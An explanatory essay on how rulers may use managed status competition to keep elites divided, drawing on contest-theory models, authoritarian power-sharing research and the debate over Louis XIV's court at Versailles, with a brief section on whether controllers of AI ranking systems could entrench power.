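# Status competition as a tool of political control, from royal courts to AI systems

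## What status competition is and how it could keep a ruler in power

Status competition is rivalry over rank, or how highly people stand in the eyes of those around them. It happens in offices, schools and villages without anyone arranging it, but some scholars have argued that rulers also arranged it and benefited from it. On their account, the ruler sets the prizes and rules, and powerful people spend so much effort trying to outrank one another that they have less energy to oppose the ruler and less trust in one another to do it together. *Managed status competition* is rivalry of this kind, in which a ruler or other controlling actor sets the prizes and rules. The most famous supposed case is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, though historians still dispute whether it tamed the nobility.

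### The ruler's problem

A ruler needs people to collect taxes, command troops and keep order in the provinces, and people who can do those things can often remove the ruler too. They are the *elite*, meaning the people whose cooperation a ruler needs or whose joint opposition could bring the ruler down. A restaurant has an elite in the same sense, because the owner cannot open if the head chef and the floor manager walk out together.

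Regime insiders are a real danger to authoritarian rulers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some route other than natural death, an election, a vote of a ruling body or an orderly succession. Of the 303 whose removal could be clearly explained, insiders removed 205, about two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Because the count leaves out rulers who died naturally in office, it does not give the odds that any particular dictator will face a coup.

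Svolik also distinguishes between contested and established autocracies. In a contested autocracy, the leader's allies can still threaten rebellion, which keeps the leader in check, if imperfectly. In an established autocracy, such as Stalin's after the purges, they no longer can. Managed status competition, if it works, would give a leader a quieter way to move from contested to established autocracy.

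In an invented kingdom, five governors each raise taxes and soldiers in one province. The ruler's guard can beat any one of them, but not all five together.

Force is the obvious way for a ruler to stay in power, but Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that repression costs too much to keep an autocracy stable in the long run. He cites a saying attributed to the French statesman Talleyrand, that you can do anything with bayonets except sit on them. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, describes a second problem. A ruler needs an army to defeat mass movements from outside the regime, but that army can overthrow the ruler from within. It can also stand aside when a mass movement challenges the ruler.

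The ruler can instead pay for loyalty. This is a form of *co-optation*, which means securing the loyalty of possible opponents by giving them benefits or positions. A head teacher co-opts the loudest critic among the parents by inviting them onto the school committee. But a governor who is given land can use it to fund soldiers. According to *Frenemies* (Cuttner, 2021), the central tension of dealing with an inner circle is that its members can turn the riches, power and access that keep them loyal against the ruler. Promises of later payment have a different weakness. The economist Roger Myerson (2008) points out that supporters work for a leader because they expect a reward, but a leader who has beaten every rival may be tempted not to give it.

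A title costs almost nothing to create and, by itself, brings its holder no troops, so honours could in principle avoid both difficulties. In practice, they rarely came without power or wealth. Most nobles who served in a European prince's household combined high rank with political office, according to Jeroen Duindam's *The Court as a Meeting Point* (2018), and closeness to the prince let them help distribute wealth. Rulers who appeared to control nobles through honours may therefore often have been paying them. Honours may also alienate the members of the elite who do not receive them, a problem that Gerschewski raises about co-optation in general in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*.

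### What a ruler can and cannot hand out

*Status* is a person's standing in the eyes of others, as distinct from wealth or the power to command. A retired schoolteacher with little money and no authority may still be the person the whole town greets first. Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, take this distinction from the sociologist Max Weber and describe status as a kind of reputation that exists in people's shared beliefs. A ruler can hand over gold directly but not status, because status depends on what other people believe.

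The ruler can hand out *recognition*, which is a public act or signal, such as a title, medal or prominent placement, that shows others that someone ranks high. An employee-of-the-month photograph is recognition, but whether it raises the employee's status depends on colleagues, who may think the manager plays favourites. The *grantor* is the person or body that decides who receives recognition, in this case the manager. *Independent standing* is status that does not depend on the grantor, as when customers ask for an employee by name.

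Titles are usually *positional goods*, things whose value depends on others having less of them. A front-row seat is another example, since not everyone can sit in front. If the ruler names all five governors First Governor, the title loses its value because it no longer sets any of them apart. Honours are cheap to grant, but they stay valuable only while most of the elite goes without them.

Recognition also has to be public enough to become *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2002) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that the others expect a prompt start. The delay becomes common knowledge once somebody announces it aloud. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* applies the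 idea to presidential inaugurations, which matter less for their content than for the fact that all the viewers know the others are watching too. The article draws on *Rational Ritual* (2001), in which Michael Chwe argues that people support an authority more readily when more of the others do, and that public ceremonies let them see this support.

A ceremony can also endanger the ruler. An assembly that shows five governors which of them ranks first could also show them that all five are angry with the ruler. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him, as Svolik recounts, and within three days he was under arrest.

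### Dominance, prestige and institutional rank

People defer to someone with *dominance* because they fear being hurt, and to someone with *prestige* because they admire that person's ability, as when villagers copy the best farmer. Psychologists disagree about whether both produce status.

*Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) tested this with 240 traits, acts and events, such as being physically strong or doing charity work. In 14 countries, 2,751 people had rated how far each would raise or lower a person's status among peers. A separate group of 515 Americans rated what each implied about the person's ability and willingness to benefit others, and to harm them. Each of these four qualities, considered alone, was associated with higher status. When all four were in one statistical model, the ability and willingness to benefit others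 remained strong predictors, with standardised effects between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm had a small effect for men (0.11) and no reliable effect for women. Willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either.

Participants judged short descriptions of people they had no reason to fear, so their answers don't show how courtiers behave around a tyrant. The answers do suggest that a threat alone produces obedience without much esteem. A ruler who wants governors to desire a title probably needs to make it look like a mark of merit or service.

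Titles fit neither dominance nor prestige well. In *Neither Dominance nor Prestige*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a third category, *institutional rank*, which is the standing that an institution confers on a mayor, priest or professor and that others must honour regardless of what they privately think of the holder. He suggests that people respond to dominance with fear, to prestige with admiration and to rank with resentment. The proposal comes from an essay and has not been tested, and one reader replied that rank is only dominance exercised through an institution. The category is still useful because rank is the only form of status that a ruler can create by decree. It is unclear how much of that rank then turns into prestige.

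### The five links

Suppose the ruler of the five provinces creates a single title, First Governor. Its holder sits at the ruler's right hand at a yearly assembly, and each year the ruler may let the holder keep the title or give it to someone else. For this to protect the ruler, five things have to happen in order.

There must be *one grantor*. The five governors want standing, and the ruler controls the only source of it that they take seriously, so a governor who wants to rise depends on pleasing the ruler. Evidence that the governors value the regard of a church, a foreign court or their own soldiers as much as the title would count against this link. So would evidence that custom decides who gets the title, for example by always giving it to the eldest.

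Dependence on the ruler makes governors worry when their rank is *visible and insecure*. The ruler announces the ranking in public and keeps the right to change it. Each governor then knows where all five stand, that the other four know it too, and that the ranking may change next year. Dependence does not cause this worry if a title passes from father to son, if the ruler could legally revoke it but never does, or if nobody outside the palace notices it.

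The governors' worry must then lead to *costly competition*. They spend money, time and attention on gifts, clothes, long stays in the capital and gossip about one another. Economists study this pattern with formal models of contests. The ruler benefits because the governors use up their resources on things of no military use. It would be evidence against this link if spending stayed flat when the title was at stake, or if the spending left the competitors stronger. For example, a governor who raises a splendid regiment to impress the ruler spends a great deal but becomes more dangerous.

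Status competition could also *weaken ties among rivals*. When one governor's gain is another's loss, governors come to distrust each other, so one who thinks of rebellion dares not sound out the others. Cohesion does seem to matter. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that even elites with a large share of power lose their influence over a dictator when conflicting interests keep them from agreeing on when or how to act. But this argument covers the effects of existing disunity and leaves open whether a contest for honours creates any.

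The contest might instead unite the governors against the ruler. The Mercatus Center's *Inter-Elite Competition and Institutional Destruction* predicts that because the supply of top positions barely grows (the United States has 435 representatives, 100 senators and one president), more aspirants will mean more frustrated ones, and the most ambitious and ruthless of those will become a counter-elite. Naming one First Governor leaves four others with the same grievance. Perhaps they would keep hoping if the title moved every year, but band together if it were held for life. If the plotters are mostly governors whom the ruler passed over, and they found each other through the competition, the link has failed. Quiet governors don't prove that it held, because each may be waiting for somebody else to take the risk.

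The last link is *loss of independent standing*. After years of absence and expense, a governor has no standing at home without the ruler's favour. There is serious historical evidence against this link. Court titles and offices helped to define the ranks of local and regional elites (Duindam 2024, *A Global Social History of Princes, Courts and Elites*), so a grant from the centre could raise its holder's standing in the province. Even elites whom rulers had raised up for their loyalty tended to escape control. The Ottoman janissaries, soldiers whom the sultans recruited through a levy of Christian boys, gradually gained rights and became a power bloc that lasted for generations. The religious disciples who had served Shah Ismail of Persia became unruly landed magnates within two generations.

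The full explanation requires all five links to hold. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold together about one time in three. The links are surely not independent, and a ruler might benefit from a few of them without the rest. Still, even vivid evidence for one link cannot replace evidence on the other four.

### Use, intent and effect

Accounts of clever kings often treat three separate claims as one: that rulers used honours, that they did so to weaken the elite, and that they succeeded.

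The claim about use is easy to establish. Duindam calls the ruler the fountain of honours, and finds that courts across Eurasia were centres of promotion and distinction. Intent is harder to establish, because a ruler has many reasons to give out a title. Clark's *Distributing Status*, a study of state honours in the British Isles, France and the Low Countries, treats discipline as one function of honours, alongside cultural power, collective power and status power. The ruler of the five provinces might have created the title to reward a good harvest. To show that the title was meant to divide, a historian would want letters, instructions to ministers, or a run of decisions that makes sense only with that aim.

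Status competition can have different effects from those a ruler intended. A ruler may try to set the governors against each other and fail, or may start a feud by honoring one of them purely out of gratitude. Showing that the competition had an effect requires comparing, for example, the same elite before and after a change in the rules, or similar elites under different rules. Without such a comparison, the governors' obedience may be due entirely to low taxes or a strong royal guard.

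Duindam raises a problem for claims about both rulers' intent and the effect of status competition. Rule by playing courtiers off against one another, as the sociologist Norbert Elias described it, seems to need what Duindam calls "mastermind-kings", and hereditary succession could not reliably supply them. Many kings left ruling to their advisers and servants. A well-designed contest might work without a skilled king, but fixed rules would leave the ruler less freedom to make anyone's rank insecure, and the mechanism depends on that insecurity.

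### The question about AI

Ranking algorithms, the software that determines which posts, people or products each user sees first, now partly determine who gets noticed, and conversational AI systems give praise and recommendations directly. Ridgeway and Markus write that social media already plays a powerful and little-understood part in creating status, raising some people and challenging others, often overnight. Those who control such systems may therefore be able to act as grantors on a scale no court could match. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than anything seen so far. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, the researcher Rose Hadshar warns that this could happen gradually as well as through AI-enabled coups. A narrower question is whether control over attention and recognition could be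 one gradual route to *entrenchment*, making a hold on power hard to reverse, with little use of force. Acting as grantors would not be enough. The controllers would also need people to care about the ranking, devote a lot of resources to it, trust each other less because of it, and end up with no standing anywhere else.

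## Models of why rivals for rank overspend and fail to unite

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of two of the five links, costly competition and weaker ties among rivals. These models can show what governors would do if they pursued certain goals sensibly, but not that real governors behaved that way. Building a model also forces people to state assumptions that a story can leave out. The models of overspending apply fairly directly to honours, but the best-known models of why rivals fail to unite are about bribes and punishment, so applying them to honours takes a further argument.

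### The Tullock contest

In a Tullock contest, each rival's chance of winning a prize equals that rival's share of the total effort. It works like a raffle in which someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning, and nobody gets the ticket money back. The economist Gordon Tullock used the model to study rent-seeking, or spending resources to capture a benefit rather than create one. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the study of contests to Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 and Anne Krueger's of 1974.

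Suppose n identical rivals compete for a title worth V to whoever wins it. One rival spends x, and the others spend Y between them. On average, this rival gains

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

An extra unit of spending raises the first term by V × Y/(x + Y)². The rival keeps spending until that gain has fallen to 1, which is what the extra unit costs. Identical rivals all end up spending the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Putting these into V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1 gives

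x = (n − 1)V/n² for each rival, and (n − 1)V/n for all of them together.

For a title worth 100, the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each gains on average, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less but the group spends more. The last column is V/n², a special case of a formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). Ten rivals who compete for a title worth 100 are together only 10 better off than if the title had never existed.

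Rivals overspend for a sensible reason. If two rivals agreed to spend only 1 each, they would still have equal chances of winning, and each would gain 49 on average instead of 25. But if one spends 1, the other does best by spending 9, which gives a 90% chance of winning and an average gain of 81. Each therefore has a reason to break the agreement and expects the other to break it too.

The formula includes the title's value to the rivals but not its cost to the ruler. If a sash costs the ruler 1 and is worth 100 to each of the five governors, together they will spend 80 competing for it. The ruler doesn't need to receive any of that money to keep the governors harmless, as long as they no longer have it.

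### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that the rivals are equally capable, value the title equally and do not mind risk. They choose their spending once, at the same time, and cannot make a deal or walk away. Each unit of effort is as burdensome as the last, and the effort leaves nothing useful behind.

How much rivals waste depends heavily on some of these assumptions. Rivals in a Tullock contest hold back if each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, point out that when the cost rises with the square of effort, the wasted share halves, so ten rivals would waste 45 instead of 90. Costs rise in the same way in a related model from *Success functions in large contests* (2024), but rivals may spend more or less than the prizes are worth, depending on how large the prizes are.

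In Frankel and Kartik's own model, rivals have less room for restraint. They spend to prove their hidden qualities, and the prize goes to whoever seems best. More competitors or fewer prizes increase the waste, and in a very large field of similar rivals, they waste almost the whole value of the prizes. Making the display more difficult does not reduce the waste. If the ruler demanded pearls instead of silk, the governors would wear less of them but waste the same share of the title's value.

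In the simplest version of this model, the wasted share is β/(β + σ), where β is how steeply the reward rises with apparent quality and σ is how quickly the display gets easier as quality rises. When the two are equal, half the value is wasted. A ruler who wanted to exhaust the elite would therefore prefer displays such as expensive clothes, where ability barely helps, to examinations, which able candidates find much easier. Frankel and Kartik also note that some signalling is productive, as when students learn something while earning a degree. Similarly, a governor who builds roads to impress the ruler may also enrich his province.

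Unequal rivals also spend less. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, describes a discouragement effect, in which people have less reason to keep trying the further ahead or behind they are. A governor who has lost the title six years in a row may give up, which gives the ruler a reason to keep rank insecure. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals in contests with several rounds also spend less in total than the prize is worth. In Papazyan's model, though, people compete by accumulating power itself, like the governor who raises a regiment to impress the ruler, and in large societies a few of them end up with the power.

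### How to divide people into ranks

A ruler must also decide how many ranks to create and how many people to put in each. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, worked out which division into ranks draws the most total effort from a group. In their model, contestants differ in ability, and each knows only their own. Effort is easier for abler contestants. The designer sorts everyone into ranks by effort, and the value of a rank is the number of people below it minus the number above it.

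Among the five governors, a First Governor has four people below and none above, so the title is worth 4. Each of the others has one person above and none below, so their rank is worth −1. The values add up to zero, as they do for any division into ranks, but the division still affects effort because more able and less able people respond to different prizes.

The division into ranks that draws the most total effort has exactly one person at the top, whatever the spread of abilities. Suppose two governors share the top rank and the ruler splits it into first and second place. Second place is worth less than the shared rank was, so a governor likely to finish there tries less hard. But the ablest governors try harder, because first place now puts one more person beneath them, and Moldovanu and colleagues prove that this extra effort outweighs the loss. *Optimal grading contests* (2022) likewise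 finds that the best grading scheme always gives the top performer a unique grade. Bigger prizes for middle ranks encourage weaker contestants but lead the strongest to try less hard.

The best number of ranks below the top depends on how ability is distributed. If outstanding people are rare enough, the designer should pick one winner and put everyone else in a single lower rank. Most people then have a reasonable chance at the prize, and the rare star needs a large reward to make an effort. A separate rank for every person works best if abilities have an *increasing failure rate*, meaning that, of the people who reach a given level of ability, the proportion who go no further grows as the level rises.

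If the five governors' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which meets this condition, the paper's formula gives a total effort of 6.7 for a full ladder of five ranks and 3.3 for a single First Governor title. With only two ranks, total effort is highest, at 5, when the upper rank holds two or three governors. The rule that the top rank should hold one person therefore applies to the best possible ladder, and a ruler who can create only two ranks may need to put more than one person in the upper one.

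The effort a ranking draws also depends on how people value rank. *Social Status and Badge Design* (Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, 2013) models websites that reward contributors with badges. The best scheme is a leaderboard with a cut-off, which ranks the top contributors individually and gives everyone below a threshold the same lowest badge. If people mainly want to avoid the bottom, a single badge for everyone above a threshold draws at least a quarter of the best possible effort, while a full leaderboard can draw far less. If each step up matters more than the last, a full leaderboard draws at least half of the best possible effort, while a single badge can draw far less.

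All these results are about status itself, but they assume a designer who wants people to produce something. A ruler who wants to drain the elite cares instead about what the effort costs them, and the best ranks for that purpose could be different.

### When joining a revolt pays

Suppose a successful revolt is worth 20 to each governor who joins it and a failed one costs each of them 30. Staying loyal is worth s whatever happens, where s includes the pleasure of holding a title. If the revolt succeeds with probability p, joining is worth 20p − 30(1 − p), or 50p − 30. That is more than s only if

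p > (30 + s)/50.

A governor with s = 0 joins if the chance of success is above 0.6, while one with s = 10 joins only if it is above 0.8.

Now suppose the First Governor has s = 10 and the other four have s = 0. If the chance of success is 0.7, the First Governor stays loyal and the other four rebel. The title may even make those four more dangerous, because if losing is humiliating enough to lower their s to −5, they will rebel at any chance above 0.5. Since money can be divided and first place cannot, the ruler could instead give each governor a pension worth 2, which adds up to the same 10 and raises everyone's threshold to 0.64.

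The hope of winning next year might keep the losers loyal, but they spend most of what that hope is worth on the contest itself. If five governors compete for a title worth 10, each spends 1.6 under the Tullock formula for a one-in-five chance, which is worth 2. The remaining 0.4 raises the threshold only from 0.6 to 0.608. The ruler can still gain if the spending leaves the governors too weak to have much chance of success, even though it also leaves them little reason to be loyal.

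A title may also become worthless when the ruler who granted it falls. If loyal governors lose s in a successful revolt, the threshold becomes (30 + s)/(50 + s), and a title worth 10 raises it to 0.67 instead of 0.8. Honours that depend entirely on the ruler therefore secure less loyalty when the ruler looks weak, unless the holder is powerful enough to save the ruler single-handedly.

### Power-sharing between dictators and allies

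The chance that a revolt succeeds depends on how many others join. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model allies who each have slightly different private information about what a challenger would pay them. An ally rebels if the expected reward is greater than

ρ × (r + b),

where ρ is the share of allies needed for success, r is the punishment for a failed revolt and b is the benefit of loyalty. In the governors' example, r is 50, the gap between gaining 20 and losing 30. If half the allies must rebel and loyalty brings nothing, the reward has to exceed 25, so an offer of 20 is too small. Adding 10 to the benefits of loyalty has the same effect as adding 10 to the punishment, which makes the two substitutes for a ruler.

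The balance of power determines how many allies must rebel to bring a ruler down. Suppose a government needs 60% of the power in the country, and the ruler personally controls 20%. By Boix and Svolik's formula, half the ruler's allies must defect. If the ruler controls 30%, two thirds must. Governors who sell their horses to buy robes could shift the balance toward the ruler, making revolt harder even if they become no more loyal.

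But the ruler may use a stronger position to take still more. Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) models this as the route from a contested to an established dictatorship, which the allies try to block by threatening a coup. Boix and Svolik add that allies often cannot tell whether a ruler who pays them less is cheating or has run short of money. Councils and legislatures where allies can check the accounts make deals last longer, though even these institutions fail once the ruler has become too strong. Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* argues that rebel leaders who win power can also make credible deals with their commanders because they fought together for so long.

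These results mostly concern money, offices and fear. Boix and Svolik's benefits include government revenue, appointments and favourable policies. An honour could also count as a benefit if the allies valued it, but the ruler would have little financial reason to withhold it. Besley and Ghatak (2008) make this point about employers in *Status incentives*. An employer may deny that a worker has earned a bonus in order to keep the money, but has no such reason to withhold an award that costs nothing. Honours can thus avoid the problem Myerson raised about leaders who promise to pay their supporters later.

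### Divide-and-rule with bribes and fear

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, ask how rulers who rob almost everyone can stay in power for decades. They argue that a ruler's ability to bribe potential opponents deters them from uniting, so the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

A simplified version has two governors who each pay 30 a year in tax and a ruler who also takes 40 a year from a mine. If the governors depose the ruler, they will stop paying tax and split the mine's income, which leaves each of them 50 a year better off. One governor proposes a revolt. Before the second replies, the ruler offers to waive the second governor's tax this year and hand over the first governor's 30 and the mine's 40. The offer is worth 100, but only once, because the old arrangement returns next year.

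The second governor must choose between 100 now and 50 every year. A governor who values each year's income at less than half the previous year's will take the 100. The first governor foresees this and never proposes the revolt, so the ruler keeps the money every year. If the ruler also received 50 a year in foreign aid that would stop after a revolt, the bribe would be worth 150, and a somewhat more patient governor would take it too.

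The strategy works only if the ruler can make a counteroffer in time and treat the two governors differently. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate it with Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire and Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, who moved people in and out of office and both rewarded and punished them. But nobody in the model cares about rank. Honours seem a poor substitute for the bribe, because a title offered during a revolt would have to be worth more than a lasting share of power, and the ruler offering it might soon be overthrown.

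Rank plays a part in *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2020). The ruler taxes one favourite so lightly that the favourite would not resist even if everybody else did. The next group knows it cannot count on the favourite, so it will accept a slightly higher tax. The ruler continues down the ranking in this way, and each group can expect support only from the groups below it.

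The model's historical example is from 1465, when French magnates besieged the king in Paris after swearing to support one another's demands. The king negotiated with them separately. He gave the strongest magnate everything he asked for and the next somewhat less, and his position grew stronger as he dealt with the rest. Status in this model means lower taxes. A title could show who the favourites are, but it's the tax relief that keeps them from rebelling.

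Fear can divide people even when a ruler offers no money and holds no contest for honours. In *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padro i Miquel, 2006), people support a ruler from their own ethnic group who exploits them, because they fear the next ruler might come from another group and treat them worse.

### How the mechanism can fail

Besley and Ghatak's model also shows how quickly a ruler can ruin a title by granting it too often. Suppose there are five governors, and a title is worth 10 minus 20 times the share of them who hold it. It is worth 6 to a single holder but only 2 to each of two holders, so the second grant reduces the total value from 6 to 4. A third makes the title worthless. The ruler may be tempted to grant more anyway, because each new grant is free and pleases whoever receives it, while the earlier holders bear the loss. Selling titles is worse, since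 a ruler who can create them for nothing has a reason to keep selling until nobody wants one. Besley and Ghatak think this is why organisations insist that only the deserving receive awards.

The rivals may also collude. Governors who meet every year can see what the others spend, which makes an agreement to spend less easier to enforce. They might also choose their own referee. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) cites the economic historian Avner Greif's work on a medieval Italian city where competing oligarchs handed power to an administrator to stop themselves wasting resources on their rivalry, but adds that oligarchs may prefer a weak referee because a strong one could seize their property. In Camboni and Porcellacchia's model, once groups are likely enough to defend one another, the ruler does better to bargain with them as a block than to keep dividing them.

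A governor can climb the ranking by sabotaging a rival instead of impressing the ruler. Camboni and Porcellacchia find that groups of nearly equal strength have an extra reason to fight, because a small loss to one can reverse their ranks. They cite the historian Hillay Zmora on nobles in early modern Germany, whose feuds often cost far more than they could directly win. Many of these nobles received high princely offices during or soon after a feud. Sabotage may suit a ruler who wants the governors to hate each other, but it destroys taxable property. It can also leave one group much stronger than the rest, and in this model the strongest group attracts the most support when it claims the throne.

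Competitors may turn to a rival grantor of status. Suppose ten governors compete for a ruler's title worth 100, and a church then creates another title of equal value. If the governors divide into two groups of five, each spends 16 instead of 9 but gains 4 on average instead of 1, and half of them no longer need the ruler's favour. High demand may attract rival grantors. Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) includes the abstract of a paper that models how the supply of positional goods responds to their price.

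Some governors may want to leave without joining another contest. Moldovanu and colleagues consider this in a version of their model where status comes from pay and people can refuse to compete. The designer does best to reward one winner and pay everyone else just enough to stay. For example, a designer with 20 to spend on five people gives the winner 16 and each of the others 1. So even if a title costs nothing to create, the designer may have to pay the people who don't get it.

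The contest that draws the most effort can also exclude most of the elite. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) finds that a designer who can choose the contestants in advance should admit no more than 31.62% of them when the field is large. Out of a thousand nobles, at least about 680 would have no chance of a prize. Besley and Ghatak show that awards can leave workers worse off overall if the shame of missing out is as great as the pleasure of winning. An employer can ignore that shame as long as nobody quits, but ignoring it is dangerous for a ruler when the people who feel it command troops, because a lower s means they will join a revolt at worse odds.

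## The court of Louis XIV and the dispute over whether it tamed the nobility

The Fronde was a series of revolts that shook France between 1648 and 1653, when Louis XIV was still a boy. His mother, Anne of Austria, governed as regent with her chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, and they faced angry officeholders, disgruntled aristocrats and a population tired of war. *Provincial Power and Absolute Monarchy* (Swann, 2003) describes how the first revolt drove the young king out of Paris and how his relatives, led by the prince de Condé, then took up arms against Mazarin. The crown eventually won. Louis began to govern for himself when Mazarin died in 1661, and he settled the court at Versailles in 1682. The great nobles never again went to war against him.

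People who had lived through the Fronde already believed that Louis gathered the great nobles at Versailles to keep them from making trouble, according to Duindam's *Vienna and Versailles* (2005). In the twentieth century, the sociologist Norbert Elias turned that belief into a theory of how a court can subdue an aristocracy. His theory became the standard account of court life, even as specialists on the French court attacked its evidence and conclusions.

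### The gilded cage

In *The Court Society*, Elias argues that a noble's rank, rather than his income, determined what he spent on his house and household. Kirkus Reviews picks out the example of a duke, whose house had to look like a duke's and not a count's. Many nobles went bankrupt trying to meet this standard. The king could rescue them with pensions and paid offices, so a noble who had overspent had good reason to come to court and stay there.

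Etiquette turned the king's favour into a visible ranking, so courtiers could see where each of them stood and whether he had risen or fallen. The best-known ceremony was the *lever*, the king's daily rising, at which courtiers entered his bedroom in a set order and handed him particular garments. Elias argued that each act carried a precise degree of prestige, which mattered far more to the courtiers than the act's practical use.

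Louis used the ranking to keep his courtiers from uniting. *Royal Bodies, Royal Bedrooms* (Gallo, 2008) quotes passages in which Elias describes a king who had to "cultivate petty jealousies" and hold opposing groups in balance, favouring one courtier and then another as the need arose. Elias thought Louis's power was limited. In his view, the king started from a position of great weakness in 1661, inherited the ceremonies and extended them, and eventually became trapped by etiquette himself.

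On this account, the nobles lost their political power. They lived in splendour while other men governed, and over time they came to restrain themselves without pressure from the king. Historians call this picture the gilded cage, and it contains all five links of the mechanism. Duindam points out that the model depends on the nobles having lost power. If they still had power of their own, the king's favour was only one of several things worth competing for.

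### Saint-Simon as a witness

Much of the most vivid evidence comes from a single courtier, the duc de Saint-Simon. According to his *The Court of Louis XIV*, the king knew that he had too few real favours to produce a continual effect, so he invented imaginary ones. He chose in advance who could join his excursions, and each night he named a courtier to hold his candlestick while he went to bed. He also noticed who was absent. If someone asked for a favour on behalf of a noble who seldom came to court, Louis would reply that he did not know the man. Saint-Simon also claims that Louis made expensive habits fashionable so that courtiers would outspend their incomes and come to depend on him.

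Saint-Simon's account contains most of Elias's theory, and he lived at the court himself, but he did not witness its early years. He was born in 1675 and came to Versailles in 1691, nine years after the court moved in and thirty years after Louis began to govern, according to History Today's *Gossip or Chronicler?*. He can't have known at first hand why the king chose Versailles. He wrote his memoirs when he was well past sixty, though he worked from notes he had kept since he was twenty, according to the introduction to *Selections from Saint-Simon*.

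He also had grudges. His family believed that another house had stolen the office of Grand Equerry, the head of the royal stables, from his father. Spangler, in *Holders of the Keys*, records his fury when that house later secured the post permanently. He looked down on ministers from recently ennobled families, a prejudice that Doig notes had no basis in law. He had also left the army young, which closed off the career that most suited a French noble. Having missed the court's most valuable rewards, he had some reason to describe the others as worthless.

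Saint-Simon's portrait of the king also supports the theory less than the famous passages suggest. He rates Louis's natural talents as below mediocre and says that ministers kept the king busy with details while they got their own way on important matters. A king might read courtiers well and still let his ministers manage him, but anyone who cites Saint-Simon as evidence of Louis's skill at manipulation should also mention his claim that ministers manipulated the king.

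The memoirs also don't make clear when any particular ceremony began. Gallo quotes the historian Peter Burke, who asked whether Louis created the rituals himself, left them to his advisers or simply followed tradition. The *lever*, at least, predates Louis, since an English visitor described one at the court of Henri III in 1584. Duindam traces the rules about who could enter the bedroom, and when, to Henri's attempts to get some privacy. In 1655 one of Louis's valets described him walking in his dressing gown into a crowd of waiting nobles and chatting with each of them. By 1687 the published account of the ceremony ran to fifty-nine pages, and more than forty people could be in the room before the king was out of bed. Gallo connects the growth in rules with the growth of the crowd. A need for order could therefore explain much of the etiquette without any plan to divide the nobility, although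 rules about the order of entry also display rank.

### What the household records contain

Duindam compared the French court with the Habsburg emperors' court in Vienna, using staff lists, ordinances and accounts from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. He finds that Louis cut the number of noble courtiers and strictly limited honorary posts after the household had swollen in the 1650s, when the crown handed out honours freely. If Louis had wanted to confine the nobility to a palace, the number of noble courtiers should have risen. The household had also peaked in the 1580s, another time of political turmoil, so large courts in France seem to have been a symptom of weak kings.

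The cuts fit one part of the theory, because a king who wanted nobles to compete would keep the prizes scarce. Louis also had a fiscal motive, since many household officers were exempt from tax. But a smaller court left more of the nobility outside the system that supposedly controlled them.

The findings on job security are stronger evidence against the claim that the court tamed the nobility. French courtiers bought their offices at great expense, and the king could not dismiss them without compensation. A family could also obtain a *survivance*, a promise that the son would succeed his father, or a *brevet de retenue*, which set a sum that the family would receive if the king gave the post to somebody else. Around 1680 the brevets for the First Gentlemen of the Chamber, who controlled much of the access to the king's rooms, were set at between 365,000 and 500,000 livres, while the official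 wage was 3,500 a year. The highest posts became hereditary in practice, whereas in China no family could count on passing on an office that its members had won by examination. Spangler follows the office of Grand Equerry, which one branch of the house of Lorraine held from 1643 until the monarchy fell, and cites research estimating that around fifty families dominated the top court offices in the eighteenth century.

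These courtiers also ran large organisations. They nominated people to posts in their departments, took oaths from their staff and managed substantial budgets, and only very serious misconduct could cost them their positions. They were in charge of the chamber and the table, where the daily ceremonies took place, and would not have let a master of ceremonies interfere. In every dispute about ceremony where Duindam could find out how Louis responded, the king sought to follow tradition and rank. The candlestick was the only daily honour he could award as he chose, and even then, according to Saint-Simon, he always picked someone of the highest rank among those present.

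This evidence refutes the claim that Louis governed his nobles through bedroom etiquette. He could still have controlled them in another way, because he decided who got pensions, army commands, rooms in the palace and invitations to his smaller houses. Duindam himself remarks that a French king who needed to chastise a noble had more effective means than ceremony.

### What the court cost, and how Vienna differed

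Between 1662 and 1695 the French court spent an average of 18.8 million livres a year, and a quarter of that went on pensions. Duindam gives comparable figures for the decades before Louis took charge:

| Average yearly spending, in livres | 1600–1656 | 1662–1695 |
|---|---|---|
| King's household | 3.0 million (36%) | 5.1 million (27%) |
| Pensions | 3.0 million (36%) | 4.8 million (25%) |
| Other royal households | 1.6 million (19%) | 2.8 million (15%) |
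| Building | 0.5 million (5%) | 4.7 million (25%) |
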